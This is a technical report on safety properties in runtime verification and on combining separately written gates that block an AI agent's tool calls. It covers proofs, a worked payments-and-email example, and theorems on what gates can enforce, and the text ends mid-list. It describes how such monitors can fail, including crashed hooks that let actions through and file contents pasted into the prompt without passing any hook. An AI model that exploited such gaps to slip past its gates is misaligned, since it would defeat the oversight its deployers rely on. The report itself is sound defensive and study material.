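# Alpern–Schneider safety properties and the stacking of runtime constraints on AI agents

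## Constraints on an AI agent and the question of stacking them

In computer science, a safety property is a requirement that some bad thing never happens while a program runs. For example, two processes must never write to the same record at once, or a lift must never move with its doors open. In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider described such properties topologically, and their description implies that several safety properties taken together make one safety property. They were writing about concurrent programs, but the idea now matters to people who deploy AI agents. A common way to constrain an agent is to enforce rules on it while it runs, and those rules often come from people who did not coordinate. In this report, a stack is a set of constraints on one agent that are specified and checked separately.

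### Tool calls and gates

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, which are functions that open files, send messages or make payments. Even then, the model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The model emits a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, ordinary code carries out the request, and the result goes back into the conversation, where the model uses it to choose the next step. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop with a weather lookup, in which the application fetches the temperature in Paris and returns it to the model, which then writes its answer.

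An agent's request can be checked before it is executed. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users and organisations attach small scripts called hooks. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, one kind runs after the model has filled in a call's parameters but before the call executes, and can block the call by returning "deny". AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers something similar for agents in general. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a gateway that intercepts the traffic between an agent and its tools and evaluates every request against a store of policies. AWS expects security, compliance and operations teams to write those policies without touching the agent's code.

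A monitor is any mechanism that watches one run as it happens and can intervene. A gate is a monitor that decides on each proposed action before the action takes effect. The timing matters because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. A monitor that detects a leak after it happens can raise an alarm, but a gate can prevent the leak.

However, a gate on tool calls doesn't check content that reaches the prompt another way. When a Claude Code user mentions a file with an @ sign, the program by default pastes the file's contents into the prompt. This involves no tool call, so no hook fires, even if someone wrote one to guard file reading. The *Hooks reference* warns about this and points to a separate rule that blocks the relevant paths.

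### One assistant with three constraints

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a gate can enforce, using the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. A slightly altered version of that assistant will serve here. It acts for one user, it can read files, send email and transfer money, and it receives a notice if the user withdraws its permission to act. Three teams have each written one rule for it:

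- The security team's file rule: once the assistant has read a file with a confidential label, it sends no email.
- The finance team's transfer cap: transfers on any one day add up to at most $1,000.
- The legal team's revocation rule: after the user revokes access, the assistant sends nothing further, neither email nor money.

The cap and the revocation rule adapt two of Ray's rules. The file rule relies on a label, which code can read. It replaces Ray's rule about personal data in the body of an email, because only a fallible judge can recognise such data.

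Each of these is a constraint, meaning one rule on the agent's behaviour as its author wrote it. Constraints from different authors need a common form before they can be compared, and the theory defines one in terms of whole runs. A trace is the sequence of steps in one run. Alpern and Schneider used infinite sequences of program states, and treated a program that stops as repeating its last state forever. For an agent, it is easier to list the tool calls and the events that the agent receives, and to pad a finished run with steps that do nothing. A prefix is the finite beginning of a trace, up to some step. A monitor can observe only a prefix at any moment, since the rest of the run has not happened yet.

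A property is a set of traces, and a run satisfies the property if its trace is in the set. The transfer cap, for example, is the set of all possible traces in which no day's transfers exceed $1,000, including those in which the assistant never touches the account. This definition is useful for combining constraints. A run obeys all three constraints exactly when its trace is in all three sets, so the conjunction of the constraints is the intersection of the sets, and questions about stacked constraints become questions about sets.

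The gate cannot enforce any of the three rules by looking only at the current call. Whether an email is acceptable depends on which files the assistant opened earlier, and whether a transfer is acceptable depends on the day's total so far and on a clock that the gate can trust. The gate therefore has to keep track of the prefix. Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), does this by keeping a list of every tool call's inputs and outputs together with the state of the tools. It then checks whether adding the proposed call to that list would leave the agent compliant. In one example, it refuses a call because the agent has not yet called the authentication tool.

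Here is one day in the life of the assistant, with a gate for each rule.

| Proposal or event | File rule | Transfer cap | Revocation rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the lunch menu | allow | allow | allow | takes effect |
| Transfer $600 to Ana | allow | allow (total $600) | allow | takes effect |
| Read the payroll file, labelled confidential | allow | allow | allow | takes effect |
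| Email Ana | block | allow | allow | blocked |
| Transfer $500 to Ben | allow | block (total would be $1,100) | allow | blocked |
| Transfer $300 to Ben | allow | allow (total $900) | allow | takes effect |
| The user revokes access | – | – | – | event, nothing to decide |
| Transfer $50 to Ben | allow | allow (total would be $950) | block | blocked |

Four actions took effect, two reads and two transfers. They make up the committed trace, which leaves out actions that the assistant proposed but that never took effect. A gate is judged by the committed trace. The assistant tried to send an email after reading the payroll file, but the email was never sent, so the file rule held.

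A monitor is sound if it never lets a violation through, and transparent if it never alters a compliant run. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that blocks every call is sound for all three rules and one that allows every call is transparent.

An ordinary software fault can make a monitor unsound. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, a hook script that exits with an unexpected error code and no valid output lets the action go ahead in most situations, unless its owner has configured failures to block. A transfer cap that stops working when its script crashes is not a sound monitor, however carefully the finance team wrote the rule.

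### Safety and liveness

The division of requirements into safety and liveness goes back to Leslie Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

Alpern and Schneider made the informal "bad thing" more exact by requiring it to be irremediable. If a trace violates a safety property, it does so by an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. A prefix of a trace is bad if every continuation of it violates the property, and good otherwise. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix.

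All three of the assistant's constraints pass this test. If the $500 transfer to Ben had gone through, the day's outgoing total would have reached $1,100, and nothing the assistant did that evening could have lowered it. An email sent after the assistant has opened the payroll file cannot be unsent, and neither can anything the assistant sends after revocation.

By contrast, the requirement that the assistant eventually answers every question the user asks is a liveness property, because every finite prefix can still be continued to satisfy it. However long the user has waited, the answer might come at the next step, so no observer can ever identify a moment of violation. A rule's wording can obscure whether it is a safety or a liveness property. "Answer every question within a day" differs only by a deadline, but it is a safety property if the trace records the passing of time, because a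 day without an answer is a bad prefix.

A safety property cannot require that something eventually happens. An assistant that stays idle forever satisfies the file rule, the transfer cap and the revocation rule, separately and together. Runtime enforcement still focuses on safety properties because monitors that can only watch a run and stop it cannot enforce any other kind. Ray credits this result to a 2000 paper by Schneider.

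### Three questions about a stack

Products already combine rules from different authors. Claude Code combines hooks from personal, project and organisation-wide settings, and users cannot remove the organisation's managed hooks through their own settings. When several hooks match one tool call, all of them run and the most restrictive answer applies. From most to least restrictive, the answers are "deny", "defer" (hold the call for later), "ask" (ask the user) and "allow". Amazon's gateway instead uses the policy language Cedar, which denies every call by default, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. Cedar allows a call only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it.

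The two schemes treat silence differently. A hook with no opinion leaves the call to Claude Code's normal permission checks, whereas a request that no Cedar policy matches fails. In both, a single prohibition is enough to stop a call, and it is tempting to conclude that each product enforces the conjunction of its rules and that the people who wrote them can rest easy. That conclusion runs together three questions:

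1. Is the conjunction of the constraints still a safety property?
2. Does running the monitors together enforce that conjunction?
3. Does the conjunction match what the authors meant?

A theorem about sets of traces establishes whether the conjunction is a safety property. It holds for any collection of safety properties and requires no assumptions about agents or language models. It does not settle questions of enforcement or meaning, which we examine in the seven cases after it.

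Enforcement is a separate matter because monitors intervene in a run, and one monitor's intervention can disrupt another. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) states a proposition about monitors that run side by side, each with its own safety property, on the condition that no two monitors observe the same kind of event. The assistant's three gates do not meet this condition, because emails fall under both the file rule and the revocation rule, and transfers fall under both the cap and the revocation rule. The stack may still work, but showing that it does requires a different argument.

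Overlapping constraints can easily interfere with each other. Anthropic's guide warns that when one hook denies a call, the other hooks still run and their side effects remain. In its example, one hook logs every shell command while another blocks a deletion, so the log records a deletion that never took place. This hardly matters for a log, but it can matter for payments. Suppose a fourth team forbids payments to recipients outside an approved list, and the assistant proposes sending $500 to a stranger. The recipient gate blocks the payment, but the cap gate, running in parallel, has already added $500 to its tally because the payment was within the limit. Later that day, the cap gate blocks a legitimate $600 transfer, although no money has left the account. Each gate was correct when tested alone, but the two together are no longer transparent.

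A stack can also enforce all of its constraints perfectly and still not do what the people who wrote them wanted. Ray's version of the transfer cap limits how much any single recipient can receive in a day. That would satisfy a finance team worried about fraud by one payee, but not a team worried about the account being emptied, since ten recipients could each receive the full daily limit. The file rule is too strict. Its author presumably wanted to keep payroll figures inside the company, but the rule as written also stops the assistant from sending harmless emails, such as a lunch invitation.

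Turning a requirement into a formal rule introduces errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark of planning problems, GPT-4o wrote formal descriptions that were well formed 96.1% of the time but correct only 24.8% of the time. These figures may not apply to newer models or to safety rules, but a checker will still accept a well-formed safety rule that means the wrong thing, and can then report no violation when the agent breaks the intended requirement.

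Longer policies leave more room for such mistakes. *Tether* (2026) describes a benchmark policy assembled from several smaller ones. The part that protects secrets has 7 rules, and the whole policy has 24, plus many allowlists and exemptions for particular file paths. The paper calls such policies error-prone and proposes having a language model write a machine-checked proof that the policy satisfies stated invariants on traces of any length. Such a proof can catch a policy that falls short of its declared purpose, but someone must first declare that purpose, and it is not obvious who should do so for a stack that three teams wrote separately.

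## Why safety properties are closed sets and why their conjunction is one

The claim that safety properties combine into safety properties rests entirely on the definition of a safety property, so it helps to have that definition in symbols. Let *S* be the set of steps that can occur in a run. A trace is an infinite sequence of members of *S*. If *t* is a trace, *tₙ* stands for its first *n* steps, and if *w* is a prefix and *u* a trace, *wu* stands for *w* followed by *u*. In this notation, Alpern and Schneider count *P* as a safety property if every trace *t* meets the condition

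*t* ∉ *P* ⇒ ∃ *n* ≥ 0 ∀ *u*: *tₙu* ∉ *P*.

In words, every violating trace has a bad prefix, here *tₙ*. *P* is a liveness property if every prefix *w* meets the condition

∃ *u*: *wu* ∈ *P*,

which means that *P* has no bad prefixes at all.

Lamport had published a formal definition of safety shortly before, but it suits only properties that don't depend on whether a step occurs once or several times in a row. Alpern and Schneider dropped this restriction, which matters for an agent whose trace lists tool calls. One $600 transfer obeys the finance team's cap of $1,000 a day, but an identical transfer right after it breaks the cap.

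### Closed sets of traces

A topology on a set is a choice of which subsets count as open. The empty set and the whole set must be open, as must any union of open sets and the intersection of any two. A closed set is the complement of an open one. Alpern and Schneider build their topology from prefixes. The cone of a prefix *w* is the set of all traces that begin with *w*, and the open sets are the unions of cones. If one prefix extends another, its cone lies inside the other's cone. Otherwise the two prefixes disagree somewhere, and their cones have no trace in common. The intersection of two open sets is therefore also a union of cones, so it is open.

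If a trace belongs to an open set, it lies in a cone inside that set, so after finitely many steps an observer can be certain that it belongs, whatever happens next. "The assistant sends an email at some point" is open, because a trace belongs once it contains an email. If a trace lies outside a closed set, an observer can be certain of that after finitely many steps.

Safety properties are exactly the closed sets. *P* is closed if and only if its complement is open, which means that every trace *t* outside *P* lies in some cone that contains no member of *P*. A cone that contains *t* is the cone of some prefix *tₙ*, and it contains no member of *P* exactly when *tₙ* is a bad prefix. So *P* is closed if and only if every violating trace has a bad prefix, which is the definition of safety.

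Alpern and Schneider state this correspondence without proof. They credit it to Gordon Plotkin, who proposed it to them privately in 1984 after reading work by Michael Smyth.

Closed sets can also be described in terms of limits, which is often easier to apply. A set of traces is closed if and only if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. A sequence of traces converges to *t* if, for every *n*, all but finitely many of them agree with *t* on the first *n* steps. Pasqua and Mastroeni, in *On topologies for (hyper)properties*, give the example of traces that consist of *n* copies of *a* followed by *b* forever. As *n* grows, these converge to *a* forever. If *a* is an idle step and *b* is an email, every trace in the sequence contains an email but the limit contains none, so "the assistant sends an email at some point" is not closed.

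Roşu (2012) found no written proof in the literature that the two descriptions agree, so he gave one in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*. Suppose every prefix of *t* is good for *P*. Then for each *n* there is a trace in *P* that begins with *tₙ*, and these traces converge to *t*. Conversely, if traces in *P* converge to *t*, each prefix of *t* is also a prefix of one of them, and is therefore good. So a closed set is one that contains every trace whose prefixes are all good. A safety property is thus determined by its good prefixes, which suits runtime monitoring because a monitor only ever sees a prefix.

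Roşu also found that there are as many safety properties as real numbers. Each rule in a policy language is a finite text, so any such language has far fewer rules than that and cannot express every safety property.

### Intersections and unions

The intersection of any collection of safety properties, finite or infinite, is a safety property, because an intersection of closed sets is closed. The complement of the intersection is the union of the complements, each of which is open, and a union of open sets is open.

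The same result follows from bad prefixes without any topology. A trace *t* outside the intersection violates at least one of the properties, say *Pᵢ*. Since *Pᵢ* is a safety property, *t* has a prefix with no continuation in *Pᵢ*. The intersection lies inside *Pᵢ*, so that prefix has no continuation in the intersection either, which makes it a bad prefix for the intersection. This argument also shows that any run that breaks the conjunction breaks some individual rule within a finite number of steps.

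Infinite collections matter in practice because many ordinary rules are infinite conjunctions. The transfer cap combines one rule for each day. The security team's file rule, which forbids email once the assistant has read a confidential file, combines one rule for each *n*: if step *n* reads a confidential file, no later step sends an email.

A conjunction of safety properties is a safety property because each rule in it is closed. The fact that a conjunction only adds restrictions would not be enough, because a stricter requirement can fail to be a safety property. For example, the set of all traces is a safety property, but removing the single trace in which the assistant idles forever leaves "the assistant does something eventually", which is not one.

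Unions correspond to rules with alternatives, such as "either the assistant sends no email or it makes no transfers". The union of two safety properties *P* and *Q* is also a safety property, because a trace outside both has a bad prefix for *P* and a bad prefix for *Q*, and the longer of the two is bad for the union. The argument extends to any finite number of properties, but with infinitely many there may be no longest bad prefix.

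An infinite union of safety properties need not be a safety property. For example, "the trace contains only finitely many *b*'s" is the union, over all *n*, of the properties "no *b* after step *n*". Each of these is a safety property, because no continuation can repair a *b* that occurs after step *n*. The union is not a safety property, because the trace *b* forever violates it but has no bad prefix, since every prefix can be continued with no further *b*. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, place requirements like this in a separate class called persistence properties, which require something to hold continuously from some point on. If *b* is an email, a gate can enforce a limit of 50 emails or of 5,000 but cannot enforce "some finite number".

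Some infinite unions of safety properties are still safety properties. For example, "the assistant pays only one recipient during the whole run" is a union with one member for each possible recipient, and any prefix that includes a payment to a second recipient is a bad prefix for it.

Proving that intersections of safety properties are safe takes fewer assumptions than proving it for unions. Manolios and Trefler (2003), in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, work with the closure of a property, cl(*P*), which for traces is the set of all traces whose prefixes are all good for *P*. *P* is a safety property if cl(*P*) = *P*. The proof for intersections requires only that every set lies inside its closure and that if one set contains another, its closure contains the other's closure. The closure of the intersection then lies inside cl(*Pᵢ*) = *Pᵢ* for every *i*, and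 so inside the intersection itself. Unions also require that the closure of a union of two sets is the union of their closures. Manolios and Trefler study requirements on the whole tree of a program's possible runs, and this condition fails for one of their two closures for trees. Under that closure, a union of two safety properties may not be a safety property, though an intersection still is.

### Liveness properties do not combine this way

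In the same topology, liveness properties are the dense sets, those that share a trace with every nonempty open set. Every nonempty open set contains a cone, so a set is dense exactly when it has a member in every cone. This means that every prefix has a continuation inside the property, which is the definition of liveness.

The intersection of two dense sets need not be dense. Let *Lₐ* be the property "from some point on, every step is *a*", and let *L_b* be the same property for a different step *b*. Any prefix has a continuation in *Lₐ* and another in *L_b*, so both are liveness properties. No trace is in both, so their intersection is empty and therefore not dense. Alpern and Schneider note in a footnote that Plotkin disliked the definition of liveness for this reason.

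They also prove the stronger result that, if *S* has at least two members, *every* property *P* is the intersection of two liveness properties, *P* ∪ *Lₐ* and *P* ∪ *L_b*. Both unions are liveness properties because adding traces to a dense set leaves it dense. A trace in both unions is either in *P* or in both *Lₐ* and *L_b*, which are disjoint, so the intersection is exactly *P*. Plotkin had already proved a version of this for properties written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Describing a requirement as a conjunction of liveness properties therefore doesn't distinguish it from any other requirement. Even the transfer cap is the conjunction of "the cap holds, or the run ends in endless idling" and "the cap holds, or the run ends in endless email".

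Alpern and Schneider consider two narrower definitions of liveness and reject both as too narrow. Uniform liveness requires a single continuation that works after every prefix. Absolute liveness requires a nonempty property whose traces remain in it whatever prefix is put in front of them. This excludes "every request eventually gets a response", because a trace with no requests or responses satisfies that requirement but stops satisfying it if a request is put in front. Neither definition would have met Plotkin's objection, because *Lₐ* and *L_b* satisfy both and their intersection is still empty.

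Although liveness properties combine badly with one another, each property does split neatly into a safety part and a liveness part. The closure cl(*P*) is the smallest safety property that contains *P*, and it exists because the intersection of all the safety properties containing *P* is itself one. Then

*P* = cl(*P*) ∩ (*P* ∪ the complement of cl(*P*)).

The second set is a liveness property because every prefix has a continuation in it. A prefix that is good for *P* has a continuation in *P*, and all continuations of a bad prefix lie outside cl(*P*). Suppose the assistant must eventually ask the user for confirmation and do nothing but read files before then. The safety part forbids anything except reading before the question, and the liveness part requires that the assistant eventually ask it. The paper is known largely for this decomposition. SIGOPS's *2018 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize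 in Distributed Computing* (2018) credits the paper with giving "semantic legitimacy" to the division into safety and liveness.

### Conjunctions that nothing satisfies

Manna and Pnueli recommend specifying a program as a list of separate properties. One advantage they see is that the person writing the list does not have to "worry about how they interact with one another". They worry that such a list may be too weak, since a program that does nothing can satisfy a list of prohibitions. A list can also be too strict, and the theorem does not rule this out, because the empty set is a safety property. Every trace violates it, and the empty prefix is already a bad prefix. If one team requires the first step to be a file read and another requires it to be an email, the conjunction is closed but empty.

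Checking the rules in pairs does not rule this out. Suppose that three teams each restrict the assistant's first step:

- Security allows a read or an email.
- Finance allows an email or a transfer.
- Legal allows a transfer or a read.

Any two of these rules have a permitted first step in common, but the three together have none.

If *S* is finite and every finite selection from an infinite collection of rules has a trace that satisfies it, then some trace satisfies all the rules. Topologists call this compactness, and it can fail when *S* is infinite. To prove it for finite *S*, number the rules 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is always possible for rules written as finite texts. For each *k*, pick a trace that satisfies rules 1 to *k*. There are only finitely many possible first steps, so infinitely many of the picks share a first step. Among those, infinitely many also share a second step, and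 so on. These shared steps form a trace *t*. Now take any rule, say rule 7. Every prefix of *t* begins infinitely many picks, including some with *k* ≥ 7, which satisfy rule 7. So every prefix of *t* can be extended to a trace that satisfies rule 7, and since rule 7 is closed, *t* satisfies it too.

The argument fails if steps can carry unbounded data. Suppose that for every *n*, a rule requires the first step to be a transfer of at least *n* dollars. Each rule is a safety property, since the first step determines whether it is satisfied. Any finite set of these rules can be satisfied by a transfer that meets the largest minimum. But no transfer is at least *n* dollars for every *n*, so the rules cannot all be satisfied together. A real payment system has a largest amount that it can represent, which makes the set of possible transfers finite again. In that system, the first rule whose minimum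 exceeds the largest amount cannot be satisfied even on its own.

Finiteness also limits how long a run can go without breaking one of two contradictory safety properties. Roşu uses the same repeated choice of a common step to prove that, over a finite *S*, any infinite set of prefixes closed under shortening contains an endless chain, each prefix extending the last by one step. Consider the set of prefixes that are good for each of the two properties separately. If that set were infinite, it would contain an endless chain, and the trace along that chain would satisfy both properties, which contradicts the assumption. So the set is finite, and there is a number *N* such that every run breaks one of the two rules within *N* steps. With unbounded data there may be no such *N*. Suppose one rule requires the assistant to begin by naming a number, then read that many files and send an email, while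 the other rule forbids email. Every run must break a rule, but the assistant can delay the violation for as long as it likes by naming a large number.

### Prefixes that are good for each rule and bad for both

A conjunction of safety properties can allow many traces and still forbid something that no single rule forbids. Consider "after *a*, the next step is *b*" and "after *a*, the next step is *c*". Both are safety properties, and Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, lists rules of this form among the standard examples. Suppose security wants an immediate audit log entry (*b*) after each transfer (*a*), and finance wants an immediate emailed receipt (*c*). After a transfer, the assistant can follow either rule alone but not both, since the next step cannot be both a log entry and an email. The conjunction therefore forbids all transfers, although neither team wrote a rule against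 them.

A prefix that is bad for one rule is always bad for the conjunction, but a prefix can be bad for the conjunction without being bad for any single rule. Suppose each rule has a monitor that flags a prefix only when it is bad for that rule. Both monitors allow the transfer, and one of them flags the next step, whatever that step is. They therefore detect the conflict one step late, after the money has been sent. Case 2 discusses what the assistant should do at that point.

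The delay can be longer. Suppose one rule requires an emailed receipt within ten steps of a transfer and another forbids email for twenty steps after a transfer. The transfer makes a violation inevitable, but the monitors may not report one for ten steps. By the bad-prefix proof above, every trace outside the conjunction has a prefix that is bad for some single rule. Separate monitors that recognise every bad prefix of their own rules will therefore eventually catch every violation of the conjunction, but possibly too late to prevent the step that caused it.

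The same gap appears in logics designed for monitoring. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) studies a version of temporal logic with three verdicts on a prefix: true if every continuation satisfies the formula, false if none does, and unknown otherwise. It describes a formula's meaning through the prefixes that settle its verdict. After the transfer, the verdict on each of the two rules is unknown, but their conjunction is false. In most other cases, the conjunction of two unknowns is unknown, so no table that computes the verdict on "*P* and *Q*" from the separate verdicts on *P* and *Q* can always be right.

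Closing the gap requires considering the rules together, and Roşu describes a procedure for this. It starts with the set of all prefixes that are good for every rule separately, and deletes each prefix that has no one-step extension in the set. It repeats this step because each round of deletions can leave other prefixes without an extension. In the example, the first round deletes every prefix that ends in a transfer. If *S* is finite, the prefixes that are never deleted are exactly those that are good for the conjunction.

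If *S* is infinite, this procedure can leave dead ends. In Roşu's counterexample, each sequence starts with a special symbol, followed by any whole number and then a countdown from that number to zero, where the sequence must stop. The first round deletes the sequences that have reached zero, the second deletes those that have reached one, and so on. The sequence containing only the special symbol is never deleted, because a larger number can always follow it, even though no endless sequence begins with that symbol.

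The procedure is practical for rules simple enough to run on a finite machine. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, represent a safety property as an automaton, a machine that reads a trace one step at a time, moves between a fixed set of states, and rejects the trace if it has no move for the next step. Their construction begins by deleting the states from which the machine can no longer accept anything. A machine for a conjunction tracks the states of all the individual machines at once, so it also has finitely many states and the deletions eventually end. The obstacle for a stack is organisational, because whoever builds the combined machine needs every team's rules and has to rebuild it when any team changes one. No general method covers every set of rules, since Roşu shows that monitoring even one safety property can be as hard as any problem about whole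 numbers, including problems no computer program can solve.

### When a run is allowed to stop

Everything so far has assumed that traces are infinite. In his 2000 paper on what monitors can enforce, *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider also counts finite runs as complete. A program may halt at any moment, so a monitor has to prevent any unacceptable finite run, even if some extension of it would be acceptable. A property is a safety property in this sense if every extension of a violating finite run also violates it, and every violating infinite run has a finite prefix that violates it. Roşu proves that this definition is equivalent to one by Lamport, in which every violating run, finite or infinite, has a finite prefix that violates the property, as does every extension of that prefix.

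The theorem about intersections still holds after this change. Pasqua and Mastroeni define a topology for finite runs, one for infinite runs and one for both kinds together, and show that safety properties are the closed sets in all three. Whether a union of safety properties is itself a safety property can depend on which runs are included. If all runs are finite, every run has finitely many *b*'s, so the union from earlier is the set of all runs, which is a safety property. If infinite runs are included as well, the union is not a safety property, because the run *b* forever violates it but has no violating prefix.

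A prefix is now a run in its own right, and it is good for a property exactly when it belongs to the property. A prefix that is good for *P* and good for *Q* therefore belongs to their intersection, so there is no longer a gap between separately good and jointly good prefixes. An intersection of safety properties is also nonempty unless one of them is empty, because the run in which nothing happens belongs to every nonempty safety property. Even the infinite list of minimum transfers has a run that satisfies it, provided that an assistant that never takes a first step counts as compliant. This is part of the reason Schneider can say so simply that several monitors in tandem enforce the conjunction of their policies.

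The log entry and the receipt still conflict, and the consequence depends on how one reads the rules. If "after a transfer, the next step is a log entry" means that nothing else may come next, then an assistant that makes a transfer and halts has complied with both rules, and the conjunction permits a transfer with neither a log entry nor a receipt. If the rule means that a log entry must follow, then a run that halts after the transfer violates it, but extending that run with a log entry satisfies it, so the rule is not a safety property. Schneider gives a similar example. Once a customer has paid for a service, his policy forbids the provider from doing anything except serving that customer, but a provider that takes the money and stops has not violated it. A stronger policy that guarantees the service is not a safety property under his definition.

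The choice between the definitions therefore depends on whether stopping can count as complying. The traces in this report continue a finished run with idle steps, so they treat stopping as something the agent does. An idle step right after a transfer breaks the rule, because the next step must be a log entry. This convention seems better for agents that handle money, because a half-finished transaction can be harmful even if the agent does nothing more. The drawback is that rules can conflict later in a run even though every monitor has accepted its prefix.

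The choice makes no difference for the assistant's original three constraints, because idling never breaks the file rule, the transfer cap or the revocation rule. If a prefix is good for each constraint, continuing it with idle steps forever gives a trace that satisfies all three, so the prefix is also good for their conjunction.

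## Case 1: constraints that only block actions

Only the assistant's own actions can break the file rule, the transfer cap or the revocation rule. Idle steps and outside events, such as midnight or the user's revocation, cannot. Such a constraint is a prohibition. The rule that a log entry must come right after each transfer is not a prohibition, because an idle step after a transfer breaks it.

As with the assistant's three rules, a prefix that is good for each of several prohibitions is good for all of them together, because the agent can idle from then on. Separate monitors running together enforce the conjunction of the prohibitions only under conditions that ordinary software can easily fail to meet.

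### Monitors that halt the run

Schneider studied monitors that watch one run of a program and terminate it if its next step would violate the policy. Firewalls and most protections in an operating system work this way. Compilers do not, because they analyse the program's text and so can use information about all of its possible runs.

Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, under the definition that allows runs to stop. A monitor must reject an unacceptable run at a definite step. It cannot let the run continue in case later steps repair it, because the program might stop first. It also observes only one run, so the policy must accept or reject each run without comparing it with others that the program might have produced. A ban on information flow fails this requirement, because whether a secret influences an output depends on what the output would have been in other runs. According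 to Schneider, monitors described as preventing information flow actually enforce a stricter rule. The assistant's file rule, for example, keeps payroll figures out of emails by stopping all email.

Some safety properties have no such monitor. For example, a limit on how many seconds a user can wait for a resource is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. Case 2 covers this problem.

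Schneider describes the monitors with security automata, the kind of machine he and Alpern had used to represent safety properties. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and feeds it each step the program is about to take. If the automaton has a transition, or permitted move, for that step, the program may take it. Otherwise the monitor terminates the program.

Schneider's first example is the policy "no Send after FileRead", which needs an automaton with two states. The initial state, "no file read", has a transition for every step, and a FileRead leads to the second state, "file read". That state has a transition for every step except Send. The security team's file rule has the same automaton, with reading a confidential file in place of FileRead and sending an email in place of Send.

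Schneider notes that monitors running in tandem enforce the conjunction of their policies, because a run continues only while none of them terminates it. He also recommends writing a real system's policy as a collection of simple ones, because people struggle to understand a single large policy. Different components can then enforce different parts of the collection, and enforcing each part requires trusting only the component responsible for it.

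Adding a monitor that only blocks actions can never cause a violation of another monitor's policy, because it can only rule out additional runs. It can still do harm by ruling out runs that everyone would accept.

This composition is simple because the run ends the first time any monitor rejects a step. Until then, every monitor has received the same steps, and afterwards there are no more steps to check. But a gate on an AI agent usually blocks one action and lets the agent try another, so the result of combining gates also depends on the state each gate keeps after a block.

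### The product automaton

A single automaton for all three of the assistant's constraints has to keep track of three things: whether the assistant has read a confidential file, how much it has transferred today, and whether it still has the user's permission to act. A state of the combined automaton is therefore a triple such as (clean, $0, active), where "clean" means that the assistant has read no confidential file. This is the product of the three separate automata, and it has these transitions:

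- Reading a confidential file changes "clean" to "read".
- An email changes nothing, and the automaton has a transition for it only in states that are both clean and active.
- A transfer adds its amount to the total. The automaton has a transition for it only if the state is active and the new total is at most $1,000.
- Midnight sets the total to $0, and revocation changes "active" to "revoked". Both are events, so every state has a transition for them.
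- Every other step, including an idle one, leaves the state unchanged.

Here is a run that starts in the state (clean, $0, active).

| Proposal or event | Verdict | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Email Ana the lunch menu | allow | clean, $0, active |
| Transfer $700 to Ana | allow | clean, $700, active |
| Read the payroll file, labelled confidential | allow | read, $700, active |
| Transfer $400 to Ben | block (total would be $1,100) | read, $700, active |
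| Midnight | event | read, $0, active |
| Transfer $400 to Ben | allow | read, $400, active |
| Email Ben | block (confidential file read) | read, $400, active |
| The user revokes access | event | read, $400, revoked |

If transfers are in whole dollars, the total has 1,001 possible values, so the product has 2 × 1,001 × 2 = 4,004 states. Nobody has to build the product, because the three teams' gates behave exactly like it if each gate stores its own part of the triple and an action goes ahead only when all three allow it. The number of states this avoids grows quickly with the number of rules. Fifteen rules with three states each have a product of more than 14 million states, but only 45 states in total when kept separate.

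If rules are not prohibitions, someone may still need the product to find and delete its dead ends. The assistant can idle in all 4,004 states of its product, so there are no dead ends and no team needs to see another team's rules.

### What a gate can enforce

Schneider considered monitors that notify a program of a forbidden step so that it can choose a different one, and found that including them does not change which policies are enforceable. Ray finds a similar limit for gates on AI agents, whose actions often cannot be undone. His first theorem covers properties that at least one trace satisfies. A gate can enforce such a property both soundly and transparently if and only if it is a safety property and the gate can recognise its good prefixes.

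Ray models those means as an automaton with a finite set of control states, a fixed number of registers for data such as file names, and separate counters for each key, such as a pair of recipient and day. The automaton can also check a fixed list of yes-or-no predicates, such as whether a file is confidential. The theorem assumes that the answers are always right. Case 7 covers predicates that a fallible judge evaluates.

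One direction of the proof constructs the gate. It runs the automaton that recognises good prefixes and refuses any action that would turn the current prefix into a bad one. A refusal leaves the automaton's state unchanged. The gate is sound because the committed trace never acquires a bad prefix. It is also transparent because every prefix of a compliant run is good, so the gate never refuses an action in such a run. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for AI agents, applies essentially this test, permitting a tool call only if the history plus the call is a prefix of a sequence that the policy admits.

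Conversely, a sound and transparent gate can enforce only safety properties. Suppose such a gate enforces a property that is not a safety property. Then some trace *x* violates the property although all its prefixes are good. If an agent proposes the steps of *x* one by one, then at each step some compliant trace begins with the steps proposed so far. The gate cannot yet distinguish *x* from that compliant trace, so transparency requires it to allow the step. The gate therefore allows every step of *x*, which contradicts soundness. Ray extends the argument to gates that decide partly at random.

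Ray's example is the rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have come. A system can enforce this rule if it can hold a payment back until the confirmation arrives, but Ray's gates must allow or block the payment immediately.

The conjunction of the assistant's three rules is a safety property that some traces satisfy, and the product automaton recognises its good prefixes. The theorem therefore guarantees that one gate can enforce the conjunction, but not that three gates from three teams, when combined, are equivalent to that gate.

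### Conditions for stacking gates

Suppose a stack allows an action exactly when every gate allows it. The stack is sound and transparent for the conjunction if three conditions hold:

1. Every constraint is a prohibition, and each gate is sound and transparent for its own constraint.
2. All gates judge the same action, which is also the action that takes effect if they allow it.
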